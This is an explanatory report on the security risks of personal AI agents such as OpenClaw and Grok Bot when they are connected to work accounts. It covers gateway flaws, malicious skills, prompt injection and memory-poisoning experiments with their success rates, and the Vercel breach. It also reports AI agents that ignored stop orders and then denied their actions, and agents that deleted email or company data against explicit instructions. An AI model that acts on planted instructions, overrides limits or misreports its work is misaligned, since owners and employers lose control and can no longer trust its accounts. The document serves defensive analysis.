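| How the agent got in | After the employee changes the password |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365: app or browser at home, signed in with the password | Access ends |
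| Microsoft 365: app or browser at home, signed in without a password | Access continues |
| Microsoft 365: app that runs on a provider's server | Access continues |
| Google: permission that includes reading Gmail | Access ends |
| Google: permission for calendar, contacts or Drive only | Access continues |

The third row covers most vendor-hosted agents. Microsoft treats an app that can keep a secret on a server differently from a program on someone's own computer, and the server app's tokens survive when the employee changes their password. Under Google's rule, changing the password cuts off a home-run agent completely if the employee approved everything at once, including email. Oddly, it doesn't if the employee was more careful and approved only the calendar. Google's automatic cancellation also doesn't cover app passwords.

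Microsoft does not cancel any existing access just because a password expires. The effect of an administrator's password reset depends on which of Microsoft's administration sites the administrator uses. In Microsoft's table, only actions that directly revoke the user's tokens end every kind of access.

### Why the logs show the employee

An agent with an OAuth grant acts as the user who approved it. Microsoft ties each refresh token to one user and one app, so the service can tell which app made a request but not whether the employee or the agent chose the action. gogcli is built for both people and agents, and a command the employee types can use the same app and account as one the agent runs. If the agent uses the employee's browser session instead, the service has no separate app to identify.

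Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* (2026) notes that an agent can have the user's permissions and still do things the user never intended. If the agent sends a customer the wrong price, the log shows that the employee sent it. Fortune (2026) raises the question of how a company can prove which system initiated a decision. If an agent runs at home without its own identity, the best evidence is probably the session transcript, which the employer doesn't have because it is on the home computer.

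### When the employee leaves

Microsoft's instructions for cutting off a user are to disable the account and then revoke its refresh tokens. An access token that the agent already holds may work until it expires. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* describes how to revoke refresh tokens for every user at once, which makes everyone sign in again. If an employee also has guest access to a customer's Microsoft 365, the customer can't revoke the employee's tokens, so the employee's own company has to do it.

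These steps cover only what depends on the company account. A key for a separate service works until someone deletes it or closes the account at that service. A Slack bot can keep working after the employee who installed it leaves, because its token belongs to the app rather than the employee. A shared team password in the employee's synced browser works until the team changes it. The employer also can't remotely delete the transcripts and copied files on the home computer.

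### The example household with the VPN off

In this example, the employee's company uses Google Workspace on its default settings. The employee has approved only the calendar, and has added the chat connector and the repository token. While the laptop is shut in a bag, the agent has the following access.

| Connection | What the agent can read | What the agent can change |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | The employee's events, with their notes and meeting links, and any calendars colleagues share with the employee | Events and invitations, which go out under the employee's name |
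| Work chat | Messages and files in the conversations the connector covers | New messages, if the connector may post |
| Source code repository | The code, its history and the discussions the token covers | The code itself, if the token allows writing |

An agent needs only read access to the code to investigate a failing build, but an employee in a hurry may well create a token that also allows writing, in case the agent finds a fix.

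If the employee had followed the Qualcomm walkthrough, the agent could also read and send work email and open every file the employee can see in Drive. Email gives the agent more reach than the other connections because many services send password-reset links there. The agent could request a reset and open the link, unless the service also requires a second factor.

The agent can't directly open the internal file server, the staff database or anything else reachable only from the company's network, but it may have an indirect way in through the code repository. Build systems run code from the repository automatically, and some companies run them on machines inside their own network. If the agent's token lets it write to the repository, code it submits may run on one of those machines. Requiring a colleague to review changes doesn't always prevent this, because build systems often test new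 code before anyone has reviewed it.

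## How can an outsider take control of someone's agent?

An outsider who takes over the agent in the example household gets its calendar, work chat and repository token without having to attack the employer. The attacker might exploit the gateway, publish a malicious skill, steal the agent's files with malware, or plant text for the agent to read. OpenClaw has fixed the best-known gateway flaws, but planted text has no comparable fix because the agent has to read what other people write to do its job.

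### Flaws in the gateway

In early 2026, researchers found two ways to reach a gateway from the internet even when it accepted connections only from its own computer. Both used the owner's web browser.

OpenClaw's control page, where the owner manages the agent in a browser, used to accept a gateway address from the link that opened it. The page immediately connected to that address and sent the gateway's token. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an attacker could collect the token when an owner clicked a crafted link or visited a malicious site, then switch off the agent's restrictions and run commands on the computer. Limiting the gateway to local connections didn't help, because the owner's browser started the connection.

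GitLab rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). MITRE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), appeared two days later. It includes a CISA assessment from 3 February that lists demonstration code but no real attacks. In the spring, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the flaw was still not on CISA's list of flaws with confirmed attacks. But such lists depend on someone noticing and reporting an attack, and few households would do so.

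Four weeks after that fix, Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) described an attack that started from any malicious web page. Browsers let a page open a connection called a WebSocket to a program on the same computer, so the page could contact the gateway. It could then guess the gateway's password hundreds of times a second, because the gateway didn't limit failed attempts from its own computer. Once it had the password, the page could register as a trusted device without the owner's approval, because the gateway approved local devices automatically. The attacker could then give the agent instructions, read its logs and run commands on any paired node, including the employee's work laptop if the employee had made it a node.

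The Oasis researchers carried out the whole attack in a test, and OpenClaw released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of their report. Guessing works against passwords that people make up, but not against long random tokens. The attack also needed a browser on the gateway's computer, so it threatened people who run OpenClaw on their everyday laptop more than people who keep it on a separate machine where only the agent browses the web.

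In August 2026, researchers found a related flaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's tool for setting up OpenClaw agents. Waqas (2026), in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents*, reports that the flaw let websites reach Ollama, a program that runs AI models on the owner's computer. Many people run models this way to keep their data private. NemoClaw had set Ollama to accept connections from other machines, which also turned off a check that normally keeps websites out. An attacker could then alter the template that converts OpenClaw's messages into input for the model, and so add hidden instructions to every conversation. According to ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026), a summary of a Dark Reading article, NVIDIA had fixed the macOS and Linux versions but not the Windows one. An update doesn't repair a template that an attacker has already altered.

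These are a few flaws among hundreds. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit produced the first 73, another 150 followed in the last 12 days of February, and 247 more came by mid-April. The count rose partly because more researchers were looking for flaws.

A later audit by the security company Trail of Bits was more reassuring. It confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high in severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarizes OpenClaw's own announcement. OpenClaw fixed everything it could act on in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. The audit also showed that a long-running agent needs to check its permissions repeatedly, so that revoked access ends even during a task. On 26 September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575*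 (2026) listed a new high-severity flaw in OpenClaw's plugin for Slack, which many companies use for work chat. The plugin fails to check whether a request is authorized.

### Gateways open to the internet

An attacker can take control without a browser trick if the owner has opened the gateway to everyone. Cruz explains how this happens in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study by the security company Bitsight. People want to reach their agent from anywhere, so they rent a cheap cloud server and set the gateway to accept outside connections. OpenClaw then shows an error, and they look for a way to remove it. Some turn off the check on which device is connecting. Others put a relay program in front of the gateway, which makes every visitor appear to be local and can leave the agent with no authentication. Where the gateway did require a password, Cruz found that it accepted the single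 letter "a".

MITRE (2026) reports that on 25 January a security researcher found hundreds of open control pages for such gateways and could read the logins for connected services in the settings file. The researcher also used the chat window to ask the agent to run its skills, which gave the researcher full administrator rights inside the agent's container.

Estimates of how many gateways are open differ more than twentyfold:

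- Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 on 31 January by searching for the title of the control page. Most of them still asked for a token.
- Cruz found more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. This is a running total from daily scans of OpenClaw's default port, so it includes gateways that were online for only a day.
- SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 in the first 24 hours of scanning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the figure as 40,214 on 28,663 internet addresses, so some addresses had several.
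- The same company's count had passed 135,000 later in February, according to a Register article, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*.
- Censys counted 63,070 on 31 March, according to the website longform.social, while *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, repeats reports of more than 500,000 in late March.

The last two figures describe almost the same date, so growth can't explain the gap between them. The scans use different signs to recognize OpenClaw, and some count every instance they have ever detected. About 15,000 of the 500,000 gateways had a known flaw that an attacker could use directly to run commands.

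These counts reveal little about agents in people's homes. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) found that 98.6% of the open gateways were on commercial hosting services and only 20 were on the networks of internet providers, where home connections are. Home routers normally block connections from outside, so a scan can't detect an ordinary agent run at home. The browser attacks matter more for homes because they work from behind the router. The open gateways on rented servers matter to employers too, since an agent there can hold the same work tokens.

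Attackers look for these gateways. Cruz quotes the operators of a honeypot, a decoy computer that records attacks, who saw the first probes within minutes. Some attackers ignored the AI model and sent commands straight to the gateway, using function names from OpenClaw's code. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects data on attacks, recorded only 52 queries mentioning OpenClaw, Claude or similar names on its own honeypot between 10 March and 13 April. Infosecurity Magazine reports that SecurityScorecard linked 549 open gateways to earlier breaches, but a link between an internet address and a past breach doesn't show that anyone broke into the agent.

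### Malicious skills

An attacker who publishes a malicious skill doesn't need to find the agent, because the owner installs the malware. Anyone with a GitHub account can upload a skill to ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. According to *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), ClawHub's second most downloaded skill lets an agent search for and add other skills by itself, so sometimes no person decides to install them.

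Criminals quickly began uploading malicious skills. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the security company Koi on 341 of them. By 26 February, Oasis Security put the total at more than 1,000. Some of the increase probably comes from more thorough searching, so the two totals don't measure how fast criminals were uploading. Privacy Guides' *"ClawJacked" Vulnerability Allows Malicious Websites to Take Control of OpenClaw* (2026) reports that the most downloaded skill on the skills site had been malware that stole cryptocurrency.

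According to Oasis Security, the fake skills posed as cryptocurrency tools and productivity add-ons and installed infostealers and backdoors (programs that let an attacker return later). *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a Trend Micro report from February that some of them spread Atomic macOS Stealer, an infostealer for Macs. Skills written carelessly but without malice are a second problem, because they may work as described and still give an attacker a way in. Wang, Ba and colleagues cite Cisco's finding that 26% of about 31,000 public skills had at least one vulnerability.

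OpenClaw responded by scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, found this check in the February code. A scan can catch known malware, but it is less useful when the harmful part of a skill is an ordinary sentence that tells the agent to install something.

Zhang and colleagues tested how agents react to such sentences. They chose ten skills from ClawHub's archive that security scanners had flagged and whose harmful behavior they could observe, then gave them to OpenClaw with three different models. With each model, the agent carried out the harmful action for only one of the ten original skills. The researchers then used their own software to rewrite each skill, run it, check which tools the agent used, and try again, up to 20 times. After rewriting, the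 harmful action succeeded for ten skills with Kimi-K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2.

The successful versions used fairly ordinary methods, making the malicious program look like a normal part of the setup or including a statement that the process needed no input from the user. In one case, the agent noted that the skill was probably an attack and still ran the attacker's command. The original skills were crude, so the low success rate of the criminals' first attempts is weak evidence of what a more careful attacker could do.

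Many skills also contain scripts, which run on the computer like any other program. In the tests by Wang, Tu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 followed harmful instructions in a skill's description in only 3.3% of cases. When the researchers hid harmful code in a script instead, the code ran every time, because the model didn't read the script before running it. GPT-5.4 sometimes did read it and refused, but the code still ran in 77.1% of cases. A better model therefore helps much less when the harmful part of a skill is in a file the model doesn't read.

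### Infostealers and the agent's files

An infostealer can copy an agent's files, which lets an attacker use the tokens from another computer without controlling the agent. Early versions of OpenClaw made this easy by leaving keys unencrypted. OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* found that deleted keys could remain in backup files, so an owner who removed a work token might still have had a copy on the disk.

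OpenClaw 2.0's new credential storage still doesn't encrypt keys on the disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Register.

The folder also contains information that a browser's saved passwords would not reveal. A VentureBeat article reposted by Claw Times describes a criminal's offer to sell access to the computer of a company's chief executive. The buyer would get all the executive's conversations with an OpenClaw agent, the company's production database, keys for several services, and details about family and finances that the executive had told the agent. The seller pointed out that the executive was still using the agent, so new information would keep arriving.

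This is an advertisement by a criminal, who had reason to exaggerate. The seller was also offering access to the whole computer, and the article doesn't establish that an infostealer provided that access. Even so, the seller evidently expected the agent's notes to raise the price. Those notes may be the worse loss for an employer, because an administrator can cancel a stolen token but can't undo what a thief has learned from a year of summarized work chats.

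An infostealer can reach the agent's files through a fake skill that installs it, or by a route unrelated to the agent, such as a pirated game that a teenager downloads on the family computer. In the second case, the files are at risk only if the agent runs on that computer, which is a good reason to run the agent on a separate one.

### Prompt injection and poisoned memory

In a prompt injection, the attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* distinguishes instructions that an attacker sends directly to an open gateway from those hidden in emails or web pages. Eykholt and colleagues note that instructions can also be hidden in files, search results and photos from a paired phone. The agent in the example household reads work chat and the discussions about a failing build, and a stranger may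 be able to post in either.

Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research tested this kind of attack in 2025 on a commercial assistant that fixes bugs in code repositories. It ran on a company's servers and was not a personal agent, but its job resembles the one the employee gave the agent at home. The testers acted as an outsider who was only allowed to report bugs. They hid instructions in a bug report so that people viewing the page would not see them, but the assistant read the underlying text and did. When a repository's owner asked the assistant to look at the report, the assistant carried out the instructions. The testers gained control of the container the assistant ran in and found copies of other repositories within reach.

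The person approving the work couldn't see the instructions, which weakens the developers' argument that anyone who asked the assistant to work on a report had agreed to whatever it did next. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the commands came from one of its own trusted services. In the other 2025 test, on a platform for building agents, the model flagged a piece of code as possibly unsafe but still ran it.

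Planted text can also change the agent's long-term memory, so its effects outlast the message that carried it. Wang, Ba and colleagues call this memory poisoning.

Wang, Tu and colleagues measured what happens after someone changes what an agent has stored. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe (in test mode) and the computer's own files. They wrote 12 harmful scenarios, several of which would affect an employer, such as forwarding confidential work emails, canceling a contract in the owner's name and giving an attacker administrator rights to a cloud account. For each scenario, they changed what the agent had stored and then, usually in a new session, sent an innocent-sounding request that could set off the harm. In one, they planted a note that the owner regularly approved refunds in bulk, and then asked for "the usual refund pass".

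The researchers changed three kinds of stored information: the agent's memory, the files that describe the owner and the agent's rules, and its skills. They ran 88 cases for each model, repeated them five times, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| What the researchers changed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
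|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Owner details and rules | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Skills | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

Even in the first row, where nothing was planted, the agents took the harmful action in roughly a tenth to a third of cases because they didn't stop to ask, which is worrying by itself. Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate in every row, although GPT-5.4 came close when the researchers changed the skills. The choice of model therefore matters, but planted information made even Opus 4.6 at least three times as likely to cause harm.

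Planted changes to the agents' memory also succeeded in 87.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers instructed the agents to get the owner's approval before changing their memory and identity files, the success rate of planted changes fell from an average of 87% to 5%. The success rate of legitimate changes fell almost as far, to 13.2% or less, which suggests that the models couldn't tell good changes from bad ones. An owner could presumably approve the good ones by hand, but would have to judge each one, and a false note about refunds can look reasonable.

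Zhang and colleagues tested planted text on a larger scale in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in email and calendar, workplace chat, travel and banking. Their software made up to 100 attempts per task to get an agent to do something harmful, each time with text explaining why the harmful step was necessary for the user's request. With GPT-4.1, it achieved 70.7% of its goals overall and all of them in the workplace chat tasks. Software that varied the text without this kind of explanation achieved 37.7% overall. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to the models people use at the end of 2026. The method may well work on newer models too, since the rewritten skills in the same study did.

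### How this differs from an ordinary home PC

Home computers were a security problem long before agents, because they hold saved passwords and logged-in browsers, and people click on things they shouldn't. But an ordinary PC is usually compromised while someone is using it. An agent on a timer may open a message containing an outsider's instructions at 3 a.m., when nobody is there to notice.

The agent can also act on instructions in text it reads. On an ordinary PC, a malicious email has to get a person to open an attachment or enter a password, but an agent that follows instructions in the email can send messages and run commands itself. Because OpenClaw normally runs with its owner's rights and outside a sandbox, one successful injection could in principle get the agent to change its own settings and switch off its protections. Eykholt and colleagues describe this as "an intrinsic byproduct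 of the agent's power to act as the user", so an ordinary bug fix won't remove it.

Misuse of an agent is also harder to recognize than malware on a PC, which security software has a chance of detecting because the program doesn't belong there. The owner installed the hijacked agent, and it sends email from an account the owner connected, as it does every day. A company's monitoring missed this in the IBM test, and a typical home has less monitoring.

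The comparison doesn't always favor the PC. An agent on its own small computer, with its own accounts and no access to the family's browser, has less to lose than a laptop on which someone has been saving passwords for ten years. The risk rises with every account the owner connects. (An agent can also do damage with no attacker involved, by misunderstanding a request.)

### What the experiments can't show about real attacks

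The 89% success rate comes from a laboratory, and the share of agents that real attackers could take over may be higher or lower. Wang, Tu and colleagues typed the false memories into the agent through the chat channel that its owner would use, so they measured how an agent behaves once its memory is wrong. Planting a false memory through a stranger's email is probably harder, and they didn't test how often that would work. They also designed their 12 scenarios by hand, and nobody knows whether criminals would choose the same ones. On the other hand, they tested each kind of planted information separately, and an attacker could combine them.

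In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the attack software could watch how the agent reacted and improve the text after each failure. Someone who emails a stranger's agent usually sees no reaction, but OpenClaw is free, so an attacker can practice on a private copy first. Eykholt and colleagues made the same observation about the bug-fixing assistant, which was open to the public and explained in its replies what had gone wrong. The attacker can't easily copy the owner's setup, which includes the model the agent uses, the accounts it has, and what the owner has asked it to do that day.

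Estimating the real rate of takeovers would require knowing how many agents attackers have targeted and how many they have taken over. Honeypots record only attempts against decoys. Internet scans count open gateways, nearly all of them outside the home. Marketplace figures count malicious skills but not how many people installed them or what they lost. A household may never find out that its agent forwarded a work email to a stranger, and the employer's logs would show only that the employee sent it.

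## What has gone wrong when personal AI tools were connected to work?

The clearest case so far of an outsider reaching an employer through an employee's AI tool came in early 2026. The tool ran at its vendor, a small AI company, and an attacker stole access tokens that the company held for its users, without having to mislead the AI. One token led to the systems of Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for other businesses. Other incidents that year involved no attacker. An agent used its access to do something its owner hadn't asked for or had told it not to do.

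### Vercel and Context.ai

In June 2025, Context.ai released its AI Office Suite, an online workspace for consumers where agents could build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Anyone could sign up, and one feature let the agents act in the user's other applications, which made the suite close to a vendor-hosted agent. The following account draws on Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), a bulletin that Vercel (2026) updated from April to October, and an analysis by Trend Micro, which sells security products.

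1. At least one Vercel employee signed up for the suite with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.
2. Around February 2026, an infostealer called Lumma Stealer infected Context.ai.
3. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment, hired the security firm CrowdStrike and shut the environment down. By then the intruder had probably copied OAuth tokens belonging to users of the suite.
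4. The attacker used a stolen token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace and took over the employee's account there. This opened the employee's account on Vercel's own platform.
5. From that account the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems, then listed and decrypted customers' environment variables.

Only Trend Micro mentions the infostealer. The two companies' own accounts start with the break-in at Context.ai.

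Developers often store keys and passwords in environment variables, which are settings that a program reads while it runs. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading the value back later. The attacker got variables without that mark. Although Vercel calls these variables "non-sensitive", it tells customers to treat any API keys, database credentials and signing keys stored in them as potentially exposed, and to replace those keys and credentials. Deleting the Vercel account isn't enough, because a stolen key still works on the system it belongs to.

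Vercel has not published the number of customers affected. It first contacted what it called a limited subset of customers, then searched its logs more widely and found a small number of additional accounts. With GitHub, Microsoft and others, it confirmed that the attacker had not tampered with its published software packages. Tampered packages could have spread the damage to many more companies. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after the first bulletin. The theft at Context.ai may have been wider, since Vercel writes that it potentially affected the tool's hundreds of users across many organizations.

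Neither company explains how the attacker went from having a token to controlling the whole Google account. The attacker could have gone through the employee's email, if the token gave access to it. In that case, limiting the token to the employee's documents might have stopped the attack at that point.

Vercel traces the incident to the compromise of a third-party tool, while Context.ai points out that Vercel was not a customer and that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant broad access to the company's Google Workspace. Both companies have reputations to protect, but their accounts are consistent, and the attack depended on both failures.

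Vercel may also have lost time because it was not a Context.ai customer. In March, Context.ai informed one customer it had identified as affected. Only in April did Context.ai learn, partly from information Vercel supplied, that users' tokens had probably been taken too. When an employee signs up for a consumer product on their own, the employer has no contract with the vendor and may be the last to be warned.

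A calendar app with the same permissions could have let the attacker in under the same circumstances, because the breach did not involve an error by the AI. Agents make this kind of breach more likely mainly because they are more useful when they can reach more accounts, which gives people a reason to click "Allow All".

If the employee had used an agent running on a home computer, an infostealer on that computer could have taken the work token directly, without the attacker having to break into a vendor. But each theft would expose one household instead of hundreds of users, so home agents would be a less attractive target for an attacker who has to compromise each victim separately.

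An incident involving an app that one owner registered at home would also be harder for other employers to learn from. Vercel published the ID of Context.ai's app so that Google Workspace administrators everywhere could search for it, but a search for the home-registered app's ID would find nothing at any other company.

### Bank balances in the company Slack

Shane Mac, a tech founder and investor, used Grok Bot, an agent hosted by xAI, for both work and personal finances. In October 2026, Mac wrote on X that an agent had posted a breakdown of those finances to the company's Slack. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) reproduces part of the exchange that followed. The post, a "monthly financial audit", appeared under Mac's name in the executives' channel and listed Mac's bank balance and expenses, including drains for a home gym in a barn. When Mac complained, the bot accepted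 the blame and offered to delete the post, but some people might already have read it.

The leak involved no attacker. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) attributes it to agents that shared one cloud computer. According to eesel's *Grok Bot explained*, xAI states in its documentation that every bot on an account uses the same computer and logins. eesel sells a competing product, but its description matches what happened to Mac.

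The design makes it easy to misjudge what each bot can do. If a bot for household money and a bot for work messages share logins, the finance bot can post to Slack and the work bot can open the bank account. Their owner may still think of them as two assistants with separate duties, because each has its own name and job.

In this case private data leaked into work, but the same setup could also leak work data into private chats. For example, a bot that summarizes a confidential contract could post the summary to a family chat. Mac's report is one person's account, supported by screenshots, and it can't show how often such mix-ups happen.

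The same mistake can happen with an agent run at home if its owner mixes personal and company accounts, which OpenClaw's maintainers advise against. An owner can restrict an agent's tools, but running a second agent on the same machine does not provide the same separation as using another computer with its own logins.

eesel adds that a test run of a Grok Bot performs real work. An owner who wants to see where the monthly audit will go may therefore find out by sending it there.

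### NewCore's test of Grok Bot

In November 2026, the security company NewCore published a study of what Grok Bots do when nobody is talking to them. The company connected two bots to its own employees' accounts. Over five days, the bots made 31 unprompted requests to work services, including calendars, email, Slack and GitHub, or about three requests per bot per day, according to Developpez.com's *Des bots Grok installés sur les ordinateurs des employés*. The requests read data but did not change it.

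xAI hosts Grok Bot itself, although the French headline places the bots on employees' computers. xAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes bots that have their own computer and sign in to the user's tools from there, so an employer that searched its laptops would not have found the software.

Whether these requests count as misbehavior depends on what the employee agreed to by connecting the accounts. Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026), which names Ido Hoorvitch as the NewCore researcher, describes the unapproved actions as part of the design. xAI advertises agents that are always on and return to the user only when something needs approval, which supports that interpretation. A bot can hardly prepare someone for a morning meeting without opening the calendar, so a reasonable user could expect it to read some data in the background and still be surprised by how far that access extends.

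The employer never agreed to let the bot read work messages or code, or send them to the AI provider. The bot can send them even on days when the employee has no use for them, and it can keep reading them after the employee has lost interest in it.

Other findings are harder to defend as a design choice. According to the French report, the bots ignored orders to stop and then denied what they had done, and NewCore concluded that a bot's own account of its actions was unreliable. Many people would start an investigation by asking the bot, but a language model can generate a detailed and confident answer that is wrong. A log that the software writes automatically is better evidence. After Grok Bot's August launch, eesel noted that xAI had not yet released its planned audit view of bot actions.

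NewCore sells a control for this kind of access, so it benefits when readers find the results alarming. The test also covered only two bots at one company for five days. It is good evidence that unprompted access happens, but the rate of three requests a day may not apply to other people's bots, which have different accounts and tasks.

An OpenClaw agent does much the same when a timer triggers it, but its owner, unlike the employer, can change the schedule and read the session transcript afterward.

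### A deleted inbox and deleted company data

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, described the best-known accident with a home-run agent. Yue reported telling OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and then watching it delete email at high speed. *AI agents behaving badly real world cautionary tales*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, reports that Yue had to switch off the Mac it was running on, which was within reach. Yue lost email, but the incident was not a breach at Meta.

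Yue's instruction was sensible, but a model can fail to follow instructions in its context. Instructions can also be lost when the software condenses a long conversation, and processing a full inbox makes the conversation very long. A rule enforced outside the model, such as a token that can read mail but not delete it, would have worked regardless of what the model did.

Yue could cut the power, which is an advantage of running an agent at home, but this works only if someone is watching. With a vendor-hosted agent, the user has to rely on the provider's controls or cancel the agent's access at each connected service.

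Companies make the same mistake with tools they use themselves. ICAEW describes how the AI coding tool Cursor deleted company data while Jeremy Crane, a company founder, watched and could not stop it. The tool's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. When asked for a reason afterward, Cursor produced a reply that quoted the rule and added, "I violated every principle I was given."

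That sentence is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. It came from the same kind of system whose explanations NewCore found unreliable, and a fluent confession may have little to do with the cause. The incident does show that the only safeguards, a written prohibition and a founder watching, were not enough. The coding tool had permission to delete the data, it could disregard the prohibition, and the founder could not act fast enough to stop it.

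Despite Crane's experience, professional supervision can still help. A company can keep backups, limit what a tool's credentials allow, and require a second person to approve deletions. The same measures can protect its systems when an employee's private agent connects to them, provided the limits apply to the account and not only to the approved tool.

### Has a home-run agent caused a breach of an employer?

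None of these incidents involved an attacker breaking into an employer through an agent on an employee's home computer. An attacker did break into Vercel, but through a vendor. Yue's agent ran at home, but no attacker was involved and the damage was to an inbox. The criminal's advertisement for access to a chief executive's computer comes closer, but it doesn't establish that the agent was the way in or that anyone used the access.

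Such a breach may still have happened. Home-run agents may be too new for a case to have surfaced, but a comparison with Context.ai weakens that explanation. Context.ai released its suite in June 2025, and the theft from it became public ten months later. OpenClaw became popular in January 2026, so by December it had been in wide use for about eleven months. On that one comparison, a breach would have had time to occur and come to light, although many employees may have connected work accounts only later in the year.

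Such breaches may also be rare. A home computer usually holds one person's tokens, and many people will have connected nothing from work, while an attacker who breaks into a vendor can collect tokens for hundreds of users at once. But infostealers spread in bulk and copy whatever they find, so a criminal doesn't need to target a particular household. Attackers had also reached employers through employees' home computers before these agents existed.

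Incidents like these are hard to trace, which is the strongest reason for caution. Investigators could reconstruct the Vercel attack because hundreds of people had used the same app, and because two companies with professional help compared what they knew. If malware on a home computer steals a work token, the employer may record the cause as stolen credentials and never learn that the token belonged to an agent.

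The people involved also have reasons to keep quiet. The public knows about Yue and Mac because both chose to post about an embarrassing mistake, and both were senior enough to survive it. An employee who connected an agent to company email against the rules risks being fired for posting about a similar mistake.

CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected personal agents operating in customers' accounts. An employer's software suppliers might be able to detect them too, although detecting an agent is easier than proving that it caused a particular breach.

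Poor visibility could easily hide a few breaches, or a few dozen small ones. A large number of serious breaches would be harder to miss, because some would force the employer to notify its customers, as Vercel did, and some investigators would eventually examine the employee's home computer and find the agent's files.

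## What do earlier breaches through employees' home computers show?

Attackers reached employers' systems through staff's personal computers and accounts before people ran AI agents at home. Examples from 2022 to 2024 are the breaches at LastPass, Disney, Cisco and Okta, and a series of thefts from Snowflake customers. In each case, the attacker used a work login that had probably ended up on a computer or in an account outside the employer's control.

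### Malware on a home computer: LastPass and Disney

LastPass makes a password manager, which stores passwords in an encrypted vault, and its own staff kept company secrets in such a vault. In 2022, intruders trying to get into the company's cloud storage needed decryption keys that only four engineers could access. According to TechTarget's *LastPass breach tied to hack of engineer's home computer*, the intruders attacked the home computer of one of the four.

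A media program on that computer had a flaw that let the intruders run their own code. They installed a keylogger, which records what someone types, and waited for the engineer to sign in to the company vault. They captured the master password "as it was entered, after the employee authenticated with MFA" (multi-factor authentication), according to a LastPass statement quoted in Security Affairs' *LastPass discloses second attack*. They then exported the vault's contents, despite the engineer's use of MFA. TechTarget asked LastPass how it had set up MFA but had no answer when its article appeared.

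The flaw in the media program matters less than the fact that the engineer could open the company vault on that computer. In *LastPass breach update* (2023), a security researcher asked what policy had allowed this, and what protection LastPass required if it had approved the use of a personal device. LastPass did not make clear whether the computer was an unmanaged personal device, according to The Stack, but it did report helping the engineer secure the home network. A company can give that help to four engineers, but hardly to every employee who works from home.

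The 2024 breach at Disney began when an employee trying out AI software downloaded a free AI assistant from GitHub to a home computer, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in reader comments on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security (2025). The assistant was malware. The hacker behind it got into the employee's password manager and copied session cookies, one of which gave access to Disney's Slack. The employee's antivirus program found nothing, but a second one found the malware almost immediately. According to one reader's summary, the hacker tried to extort the employee and, when that failed, published the data reached with the stolen logins.

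The AI seems to have been only the bait, as in a fake OpenClaw skill that installs an infostealer. The article stresses that the employee hadn't turned on a second factor for the password manager. That was a mistake, but the LastPass engineer had one and the vault was still stolen. A second factor on the password manager might not have kept the hacker out of Slack either, because a copied session cookie gets past it. Disney could have limited the damage by accepting Slack sessions only from computers it managed.

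### Work passwords in a personal Google account: Cisco and Okta

The attacker who got into Cisco in 2022 started with an employee's personal Google account. The employee had turned on password syncing in Chrome and saved a Cisco login in the browser, so the login was also stored in the Google account. Cisco's security research group, Talos (2022), does not explain how the attacker took over that account.

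Cisco's VPN also required the employee to approve each sign-in on a phone. Over several days, callers claiming to be from support organizations the employee trusted tried to talk the employee into approving one. The attacker also sent repeated requests, hoping the employee would accept one by accident or to stop the notifications. The employee eventually accepted one, and the attacker then registered new devices for the second factor and signed in to the VPN.

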